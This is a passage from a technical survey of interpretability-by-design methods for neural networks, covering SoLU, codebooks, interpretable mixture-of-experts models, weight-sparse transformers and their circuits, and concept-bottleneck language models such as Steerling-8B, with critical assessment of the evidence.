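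The team had made almost no progress in understanding the first feedforward layer of ordinary models. The improvement in SoLU models let them find, for example, separate early units for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, a unit responded to base64, a way of writing data as jumbled letters and digits. The unit's output weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. This is better evidence of what the unit does than a list of passages that activate it, because its effect on the output matches what activates it.

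But the LayerNorm also undid part of what SoLU was for. Because it cancels any scaling of the whole list, the denominator of the softmax has no influence on the rest of the network:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x}).$$

If a feature is spread over many units and no concentrated feature is present, SoLU shrinks all the activations and LayerNorm enlarges them again. The raters saw the activations before LayerNorm enlarged them, while the later layers received the enlarged ones. SoLU's exponential still favours large inputs over small ones, so there is still some pressure towards one feature per unit.

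Elhage and colleagues looked for the hidden features directly. One of them took a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, far more examples were unrelated after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and the sorter was not blinded, but he found the difference striking. The team proposes that SoLU models have two tiers of features, some that line up with single units and are easy to see, and others that are spread across units and nearly invisible before the LayerNorm. This may make the second kind harder to study than they would be in an ordinary network.

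The team later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A single theme among a unit's strong activations turned out to be a poor guide to whether the unit has a single meaning, especially once designers optimise for such themes. So the rise from 35% to 60% means that more units look clear at their strongest, but the network may still store as many mixed features as before. Performance recovered when LayerNorm let spread-out features through, which is some evidence that the network needs them. This evidence isn't decisive, because LayerNorm can also improve training for unrelated reasons, which is why the team first tried it.

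### Equal loss with mixed or single-meaning units

In some toy networks, giving units a single meaning doesn't hurt performance. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 possible features, about eight of them present at a time, into 64 numbers. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recover the features from those numbers. To classify a unit, they presented each feature alone and added up the unit's responses. They called the unit monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the total.

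Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such unit and five had two. At low rates, most units responded to many features.

The monosemantic units had a negative bias, a constant the network adds to a unit's input, so weak interference from other features didn't activate them. Jermyn and his co-authors therefore started all biases near −1. At first no unit was active, so training had nothing to adjust. They let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until the units began to respond, and stopped the shrinking for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

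Nothing in the finished network forces its units to be monosemantic. The starting point only determined which of several equally good solutions training found, so this is a case of selection within the Rashomon set. Jermyn and colleagues describe the solutions as strikingly different algorithms, and they were able to work out the monosemantic one but not the most mixed one. Two networks can therefore have the same inputs, outputs and loss even though a person can follow only one of them.

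Even the cleanest networks kept a group of thoroughly mixed units. The group had 65 units when the input had 64 numbers, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together, these units pass on a rough linear copy of the input, which the network uses to adjust its confidence in the outputs.

The result also depended on the number of hidden units. Negative initial biases made the loss slightly worse with 256 to 512 units and slightly better with more. Hardly any units were monosemantic once the number of features present at once reached about twice the number of inputs. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but negative initial biases no longer produced them reliably. A language model probably has many more features than units, which puts it closer to the cases where monosemantic units raise the loss.

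### Codebooks

A codebook closes the route by which weak activations get through a SoLU layer. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took trained transformers, inserted codebooks after the attention heads, the feedforward layers or both, and fine-tuned the result. Each codebook contains thousands of learned vectors, called codes. When a vector a arrives, the program finds the k codes most similar to it and passes on only their sum:

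$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i,$$

where S is the set of chosen codes. A code is either on or off, so it can't encode extra information in how strongly it is active. A codebook that picks one of 10,000 codes passes on at most about 13 bits per token. This much is a structural guarantee. It covers only the places with a codebook, though, so a model with codebooks on attention alone has unrestricted feedforward layers.

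The first test used number sequences from a machine with 100 states that can move from each state to ten others. The model reads each two-digit state one digit at a time. The last column shows how often the moves the model generated were allowed. Random moves would be allowed 10% of the time.

| Codebooks on | Active codes per codebook | Loss | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
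| Attention | 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feedforward | 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and feedforward | 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feedforward | 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the model in the third row. Its later feedforward codebooks had codes for individual states and for particular digits following particular states. There are 686 such state-and-digit combinations, far more than the layer's 128 units. The codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single unit. When the researchers replaced the active codes with those of another state, the model's predictions nearly matched the ones for that state. A person could therefore say what these codes represent and predict what changing them would do.

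However, this is by far the least capable model in the table. The versions with codebooks everywhere that nearly match the original need many codes at once, and a sum of 128 codes is much harder to interpret than a single code.

Language models also performed worse with codebooks. A 410-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with eight active codes per attention head, had a loss of 2.74. The same model without codebooks had a loss of 2.41, and a dense model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72. The codebooks therefore raised the loss about as much as removing 60% of the parameters. With 64 active codes, the loss was 2.55.

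Some codes in these models respond to things like months, names starting with "B", or football. Activating football codes throughout generation raised the share of texts that mention football from 7.5% to 47.5% when one code per codebook was replaced, and to 95% when all eight were. Other codes are easier to misread, such as one for fighting that was active on the word "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel", possibly because the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later. The comparison with single units also favours codes more than a random sample would, because the researchers began with codes that had simple patterns, such as years starting with 2, and then looked for units to match them.

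### Expert models built for legibility

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feedforward layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j \omega_j f_j(x),$$

where f_j is expert j and most of the router's weights ω_j are zero. Engineers like this design because the model can have many more parameters without more computation per token.

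Routing inputs to experts should also weaken the incentive for superposition, as Elhage and colleagues predicted from their toy networks. In a dense layer, a unit for Harry Potter uses computation even when the input is a scientific paper, so it is more efficient for that unit to represent other features too. In an expert model, the unit can be in an expert that the router rarely selects, where it uses almost no computation.

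Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) make the connection exact in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. Lining up the units of all the experts and multiplying each by its expert's ω gives a single very wide layer in which most blocks are zero. They first tested whether width and sparsity make a model more legible, using small language models trained on written records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. For each of a set of board properties, they found the unit that predicts it best, then averaged the F1 scores. A model with hidden layers 16 times as wide as their input scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a model with the usual factor of four plus a sparse autoencoder that brought it to a similar total size. Making activations sparser usually helped too, but the sparsest models were not always the most legible.

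Their own design, MoE-X, uses ReLU in the experts, which leaves many units at exactly zero, and a router that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active units. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number from the mean μ and the spread σ of the inputs that an expert's units would receive:

$$\text{active units} \approx D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

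where D is the number of units in the expert and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In an expert with 1,000 units, a ratio of −1 predicts about 160 active units and a ratio of 0 predicts 500, so the router would prefer the first. The estimate depends on the expert's own weights. When training raises an expert's chance of selection, it therefore also makes that expert sparser.

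Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X performs about as well as dense models on chess and text, with lower perplexity than GPT-2, and scores higher on interpretability than sparse autoencoders. The chess interpretability score gives credit only for units that match a property on the researchers' list, so it gives little information about what the remaining units do.

Monet goes for very small experts in very large numbers. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, have 262,144 of them in every layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so they assemble each expert from two parts. In the simpler of two versions, expert (i, j) is

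$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + b'_j,$$

with 512 choices for the first half, U_i, and 512 for the second half, V_j (here σ is the units' activation function). The other version joins a left half to a right half. Either way, 262,144 is a number of combinations. In the simpler version, experts (32, 49) and (32, 50) respond to exactly the same patterns in their input and differ only in what they output, so they can hardly have unrelated meanings.

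Two extra loss terms shape the routing. One pushes the router to use all the halves about equally often, and the other rewards confident choices. Neither term specifies which concept an expert should represent, so any match between an expert and a concept is learned.

The table compares the more accurate version of Monet with dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. It shows average scores, in percent, on eight standard language tests, with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt.

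| Parameters, dense and Monet | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 and 850 million | 46.3 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| 1.3 and 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| 3.8 and 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 55.0 |

Monet is behind by 0.6 to 1.7 points despite having slightly more parameters, and the simpler version is behind by about two to three. Monet also doesn't save computation the way expert models usually do, because it computes all the halves for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero.

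Park and colleagues contrast this small loss with the drop in Gemma 2, a dense model from Google, when it runs on sparse autoencoder reconstructions. Its average score fell from 57.1% to 47.3% with autoencoders on the feedforward layers. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to control a model through its features, but less so for someone who only wants to inspect it.

They also report that switching off groups of experts can remove a domain of knowledge, a language or toxic output without harming general performance. The labels of single experts need more caution. One expert, labelled "chemical compounds", gets some of its highest routing scores on formulas such as HClO and SO₂, but it also scores highly on "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be names for food mixtures. "Things that look like formulas" might be a better label. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*,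 a status report on work that builds on Monet, still treats it as an open question whether such designs will produce units that people can interpret individually.

### What ordinary experts learn

If sparse routing reduces superposition, the effect should appear in expert models that nobody designed to be legible. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested this on twelve models, using probes limited to k units. If a concept has its own unit, a probe with k = 1 should do about as well as one with many. Single units inside experts often came close to the best possible score, while those in dense models did much worse, and some concepts in dense models were hard to find at all. The advantage grew as routing became sparser, and *The Expert Strikes Back* attributes it more to sparsity than to the total number of parameters.

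This is evidence that the prediction from the toy networks also holds in models of practical size. But a unit that does well on such a probe may still respond to things the test doesn't include.

Even when a unit inside an expert represents a single feature, the expert as a whole may respond to many. *RouterInterp*, a 2026 method for explaining which tokens go to which expert, is based on the hypothesis that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated, narrow features. Earlier attempts to interpret routing mostly assumed that each expert covered one broad subject, and they had little success. *RouterInterp* instead finds the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict the router's choice. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its explanations predicted routing considerably better than earlier ones.

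Such collections are unsurprising given how routing works. A router usually scores an expert by multiplying the token's representation by a list of weights and adding up the products, so unrelated features, such as legal language and baseball, can both raise the same expert's score. A layer also has far fewer experts than the model has features, so most experts must handle many features. Superposition may therefore decrease among the units while the experts stay just as mixed, and someone who reads the model expert by expert would miss the improvement.

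Activation sparsity limits which parts are active, but each active unit may still connect to every unit in the next layer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, keep only one activation in four and limit the connections much more strictly.

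## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI, only about one weight in a thousand differs from zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. A dense network can spread a concept such as "inside a double-quoted string" over hundreds of units because it has no such limit on its connections. In a weight-sparse network, each additional unit uses connections that are then unavailable for anything else. This should push training towards using a few units for each concept and a small circuit for each behaviour.

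### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, mostly have eight layers, and predict Python code. At each training step, gradient descent first updates all the weights. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and −0.02 and the limit were two entries, the program would keep 0.9 and −0.4. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because gradient descent still updates it, and a large enough update puts it back among the largest entries. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

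The limit forces no weights to zero at first, then tightens steadily over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues found that tightening it gradually helped training substantially, although tightening it rapidly over the first few steps still led to a similar final loss. The limit also covers the biases and the vectors that represent the tokens. One part, a table with a fixed score for every pair of neighbouring tokens, stays dense. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which, and a person can look up what the table contributes.

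Setting most weights to zero guarantees that the model has few connections, but not what its units represent, so any match between a unit and a concept is learned. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense one.

### The smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set or `+=` if it is a string, and a line much earlier in the program determines the variable's type.

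For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They worked with very small parts called nodes. A node is one unit in a feedforward layer, one number inside an attention head, or one channel (a position in a token's representation) as a particular layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

A search procedure selects which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. It freezes each deleted node at its average value over the training text, a technique called mean ablation. If a node averages 3, later units may depend on receiving roughly 3, so setting it to zero would disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. Freezing it at 3 removes only its variation between inputs. The target task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The measure of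 interpretability is the number of edges left, averaged over the tasks.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had the same loss on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

This shows that the circuits are sufficient for the tasks. To test whether they are also necessary, the researchers froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact. Performance collapsed, so nothing in the rest of the network could do the tasks nearly as well.

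Dense circuits may still be readable despite the factor of 16. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits made of an ordinary language model's feedforward units are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

### How the model closes a string

The quote task depends on attention. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can attend to. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares with a softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to their shares.

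Suppose the program so far is `print("hello`. The circuit works in two steps:

1. At the opening quote, the first feedforward layer computes two numbers. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of quote. The other, the quote type, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the quote type to the last token. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single quote.

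For example, in the second step, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or 98%, of the attention. If +1 or −1 represents the quote type, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so they can't have many other functions. To test whether the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value on all kinds of code. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they switched off the head's output, so the description is a good approximation even outside the task. One of the circuit's nodes is positive inside double-quoted strings throughout the training data, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but the researchers chose it as an especially clean example.

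### Why the bracket counter fails on long lists

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Its circuit has three steps:

1. The vector for an opening bracket writes to three channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 combines these into one value. Its query is almost zero, so it gives every token the same share. The head therefore computes the average of the bracket detector over the text so far and writes it to a "list depth" channel.
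3. A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention. If the depth is too low, the sink gets nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If the depth is high enough, the head signals a nested list.

The weak point is the average. Attention shares can't add up to more than one, so a head that attends equally to everything can't produce a total. If b is the number of opening brackets and n the number of tokens, the depth signal is

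$$d = \frac{b}{n}.$$

Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.075. These numbers are illustrative, but the real circuit should make the same kinds of mistake.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (right) |
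| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (wrong) |

With this threshold, the model stops recognising a nested list once n exceeds 2/0.075, or about 27 tokens, because the signal is too diluted even though the nesting is the same.

Gao and colleagues found both failures in the full, unpruned model. It closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and these errors closely tracked the falling value of the depth channel. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. These failures are better evidence than the circuit's size, because the circuit correctly predicted the whole network's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find it.

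The circuit is more complicated than this description. The researchers removed a head in layer 3 that does much the same counting as the layer 2 head, and scaled up the layer 2 head to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. A full explanation also has to cover the size of the depth signal, because different sizes represent text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

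They only partly understood a third circuit, which tracks the fact that the variable `current` is a set. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the set. When the name appears again, a second head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type.

### When a pruned circuit misleads

The search procedure can also find circuits that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers and trained on two billion tokens of simple stories.

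| Width | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

On two pronoun tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. So the main result mostly held on ordinary English. But Drori then compared the pruned circuits with the models they came from and found four problems.

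The first came from a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn this rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

In another case, the full model attended strongly to the name in the sentence, while the pruned circuit attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned circuit.

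The last problem is that pruned models can fail on new inputs that the full model handles well. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned one model using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite gender to the second name works just as well. The full model must have been using the first name, because it also did well when both names had the same gender, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced models that relied on the second name and failed on those same-gender sentences.

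Part of the cause is the rescaling step before the output. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, so a few nodes that had contributed little to the right answer can dominate it. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another. A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary may switch deleted nodes back on in whatever combination hurts the circuit most.

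Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for the simplest pronoun task. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation but a similar search, so their factor of 16 compares how few parts can be made to do a task, and the model may use more. The evidence for their bracket counter is stronger, because it passed the kind of test on new inputs that many of Drori's circuits failed.

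### Whether a dense model uses the same algorithm

A readable circuit in a sparse model helps us understand dense models only if both kinds of model solve the task in the same way. Gao and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that they do.

First, long nested lists also mislead dense models of similar capability. This is what we would expect if dense models also used averaging, so they may well use the same shortcut. But other ways of tracking brackets could also get worse with distance, and the researchers did not trace the dense model's circuit to rule them out.

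Second, sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly. Their per-token losses are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different starting points, which is the right comparison because dense models also differ from one another. But this result only concerns behaviour, and much of the agreement probably comes from the text itself, since any competent model predicts a colon after `else` more easily than the name of a new variable.

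The third piece of evidence comes from bridges, which translate between the representations of a dense and a sparse model. Gao and colleagues took a finished dense model and trained a sparse one alongside it, with a bridge before every attention and feedforward layer. Besides the usual loss, they penalised translation errors and ran hybrids that begin in one model and end in the other. For hybrids that begin in the sparse model, the extra loss is

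$$\sum_i \text{KL}\big(y,\; D_i(g_i(s_i))\big).$$

Here sᵢ is the sparse model's representation at layer i, gᵢ translates it for the dense model, Dᵢ runs the dense model from that layer to the end, and y is the dense model's normal output. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions.

They then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They gave both models a double-quoted string, worked out what change to the sparse model's quote-type channel would indicate a single quote, and applied that change to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, the text ended in `return True`, which is normally followed by a new line. They edited a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose,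 but less steeply.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and two hand-picked edits between four-layer models can't establish much. The edits also don't show whether the models share an algorithm or only information. The first edit would work if the dense model encoded the quote type in any form that a linear map can reach, however it computed it. This sparse model was also trained to match the dense one, so the result is weak evidence about sparse models trained alone. Its quote circuit did resemble the one in the model trained alone, which is mildly encouraging.

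Direct comparisons of circuits give more mixed results. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the ten most important groups of connections in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. They also compared the ten most important attention heads. Many heads had tied scores, and the program first broke the ties by taking heads in numerical order in both models. This gave an overlap of 0.666, which fell to 0.028 with random tie-breaking.

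These low figures are weak evidence that the models learned different algorithms, because heads, like units, can't be matched between separately trained networks. In an example that Sheng and Fu worked through, both models went through the same broad steps using different components. A late token selected earlier ones, attention copied information from them, and feedforward units raised the score of the right proof step.

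If a sparse model starts from the dense model's weights, some of the important heads stay the same. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained GPT-2 further so that its heads pass information between as few pairs of tokens as possible. This limits attention, not weights. The sparse version used 0.22% of the possible pairs, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. On two tasks, 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions. The token pairs each head connected overlapped by only 5% to 10% between versions, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that the constraint partly reorganised the computation rather than only trimming it, although some of the change may come from the additional training.

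A dense layer can also imitate a sparse layer in a way that comparing the two unit by unit would not reveal. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small story model in which only 8 of the 8,192 feedforward units in each layer are active at a time. They then trained dense feedforward layers to imitate the sparse ones, and each dense unit ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse units. This shows how superposition can mix a known set of units, but a layer trained to imitate another may not resemble one that a dense model learns by itself.

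Some superposition also remains in the weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits, especially those for harder tasks, still spread concepts over several nodes that have other functions as well. They suggest that a small amount of sharing may be the better solution for the network.

### Connections that a dense model doesn't need

A dense model has many more connections than a sparse one, but most of them might be side effects of superposition, called interference weights. If so, a sparse model could in principle run the same algorithm without them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a dense one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained at Anthropic on English text and code.

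They first rewrote the model in terms of parts that a person can name: tokens, positions, output scores, and 4,096 features that stand in for the feedforward layer. Then they worked out the direct connection between each pair of parts. If token a contributes the vector eₐ to the representation, and the output score of token b uses the weights u_b, the connection is

$$w_{a \to b} = u_b \cdot e_a.$$

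The model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 numbers in each representation, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. Many of these products are therefore large by accident.

In one example, the model completed the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

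It survives because it hardly ever has an effect. Turner and colleagues measure a connection's effectiveness by how much it changes the output probabilities. For a connection that adds an amount a to the score of a single token with probability p, this is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\,p(1-p),$$

averaged over the text. Adding 5 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million gives about 0.00001. Adding just 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 gives about 0.1. Training has little reason to correct the first connection, even though it is five times as strong. Someone who reads a dense model by looking for its largest connections may therefore find many that do nothing.

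Turner and colleagues also measured each connection's helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

Most of the connections barely matter, but too many remain for the model to be sparse. Rewriting the network produced 331 million connections, and 15% of them is still about 50 million. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections lowered the loss on average, most of them by very little. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. With only 1% of the connections, the model performed much worse.

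Described in these units, the dense model has many slight connections that each help a little, so it is more than a small circuit plus noise. A weight-sparse model has to do without these connections or get the same benefit in another way. Turner and colleagues suspect that other units, such as parts of speech instead of single tokens, would give a sparser description. Their study covers only one tiny model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped.

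Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a very direct way to make sure a model has no interference weights. But limiting the number of nonzero weights guarantees only that the model has few connections. Experiments are needed to find out whether a person can describe what each remaining one does.

### Explaining one weight at a time

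Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text, and collected the passages where its predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read these passages and wrote 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best function checked whether the current token was `import` or `from`.

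They scored each function by removing the weight and then restoring it in only some places. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves a rise of 0.00004, the function recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.00036, those places account for the other 10%. A function passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, the remaining places account for at most 25%, and it is true on no more than half of the text. The last condition rules out functions that are true almost everywhere.

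Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then retested the best function for each weight on text the language model had not seen. They counted a weight as robustly explained only if the function reliably held up across ten further samples. The table shows the percentage of nonzero feedforward weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robustly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
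| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the closest comparison because they learned from the same stories. The other two models differ in size, training text and much else. Even Drori's models differ in their number of nonzero weights. The dense model has 1.4 million, and the sparse model appears to be the one with 0.5 million, since about 98% of its weights are zero. With fewer nonzero weights, each tends to matter more, and larger effects are easier to explain. But even among weights with effects of similar size, those in the sparse models were easier to explain.

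Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models. The functions are very simple and rarely depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens. None of them could express "inside an open string", so a weight with exactly that role would count as unexplained. The true share of weights with a clear role may therefore be higher, but by this test about 85% to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained.

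A successful function shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation. It can still reveal detail that a unit's label leaves out. For example, one unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers, so "digits" would be a natural label, but the functions for its nine nonzero input weights differ. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, so removing a single weight changes the unit's response to some numbers and leaves its response to others almost unchanged.

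## Concept layers in language models

A designer can make only the last step of a language model legible, and leave the rest dense, by inserting a layer of named concepts between the transformer and the final layer that scores the words. A person can then see which concepts raised a word's score without tracing any circuits. This applies the concept bottleneck, used earlier on bird photographs, to text, which needs far more than the 112 concepts used for birds and has no examples already labelled with concepts.

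Earlier models avoided the problem by not naming their concepts or by keeping to a narrow subject. Backpack language models (2023) give each token a set of "sense vectors" instead of named concepts. In 2024, Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and others extended bottlenecks to generative models and showed that changing a concept could control what the model generates. They added a channel of unlabelled concepts for whatever the labels miss, and in 2025 applied the approach to protein sequences. Also in 2025, Sun and colleagues built text bottlenecks for two collections of reviews and one of news stories, using concepts that ChatGPT proposed, such as "sport" and "business" for the news. Madsen and colleagues, who built Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, say all these models were much smaller than theirs and had far fewer concepts.

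Steerling has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block fully masked and filling it in step by step.

### Labels for a trillion tokens

The concept labels come from an automatic system called Atlas, which works in four steps:

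1. Atlas cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk.
2. It groups the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. It drops about 17,000 clusters whose tags don't belong together.
3. Mistral names the remaining clusters, and Atlas merges near-duplicates. This leaves about 33,600 concepts, to which the researchers added 126 labels for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to alignment.
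4. A smaller model learns to assign these 33,732 labels and then labels the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

Mistral also graded the results on a scale where 5 means a concept is central to the chunk, 3 means it is moderately present, and 2 means it is slightly connected. The original tags averaged 3.62, and the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50. The labels that the smaller model assigned to new text, which are the kind Steerling learned from, averaged only 2.94. People who graded small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

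A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, and the same model may then approve of the name. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in chunks with that label, measured by

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "goalkeeper" makes up one word in 100,000 overall but one in 500 in chunks labelled "football", its lift is 200.

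Nine people saw only these word lists. They wrote a name for each and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. In 55% of responses they found a recognisable concept, in 27% a borderline one, and in 17% an incoherent or noisy list.

In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Some names belonged to other concepts that were close in meaning or in a library classification.

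| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names, which Mistral wrote from tags, did better than the human names, even though people had written theirs from the same lists the raters saw. So the Atlas names describe the clusters well on average. But the study didn't use activations from Steerling, so it can't show that the model's "football" unit represents football.

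### Splitting the hidden state

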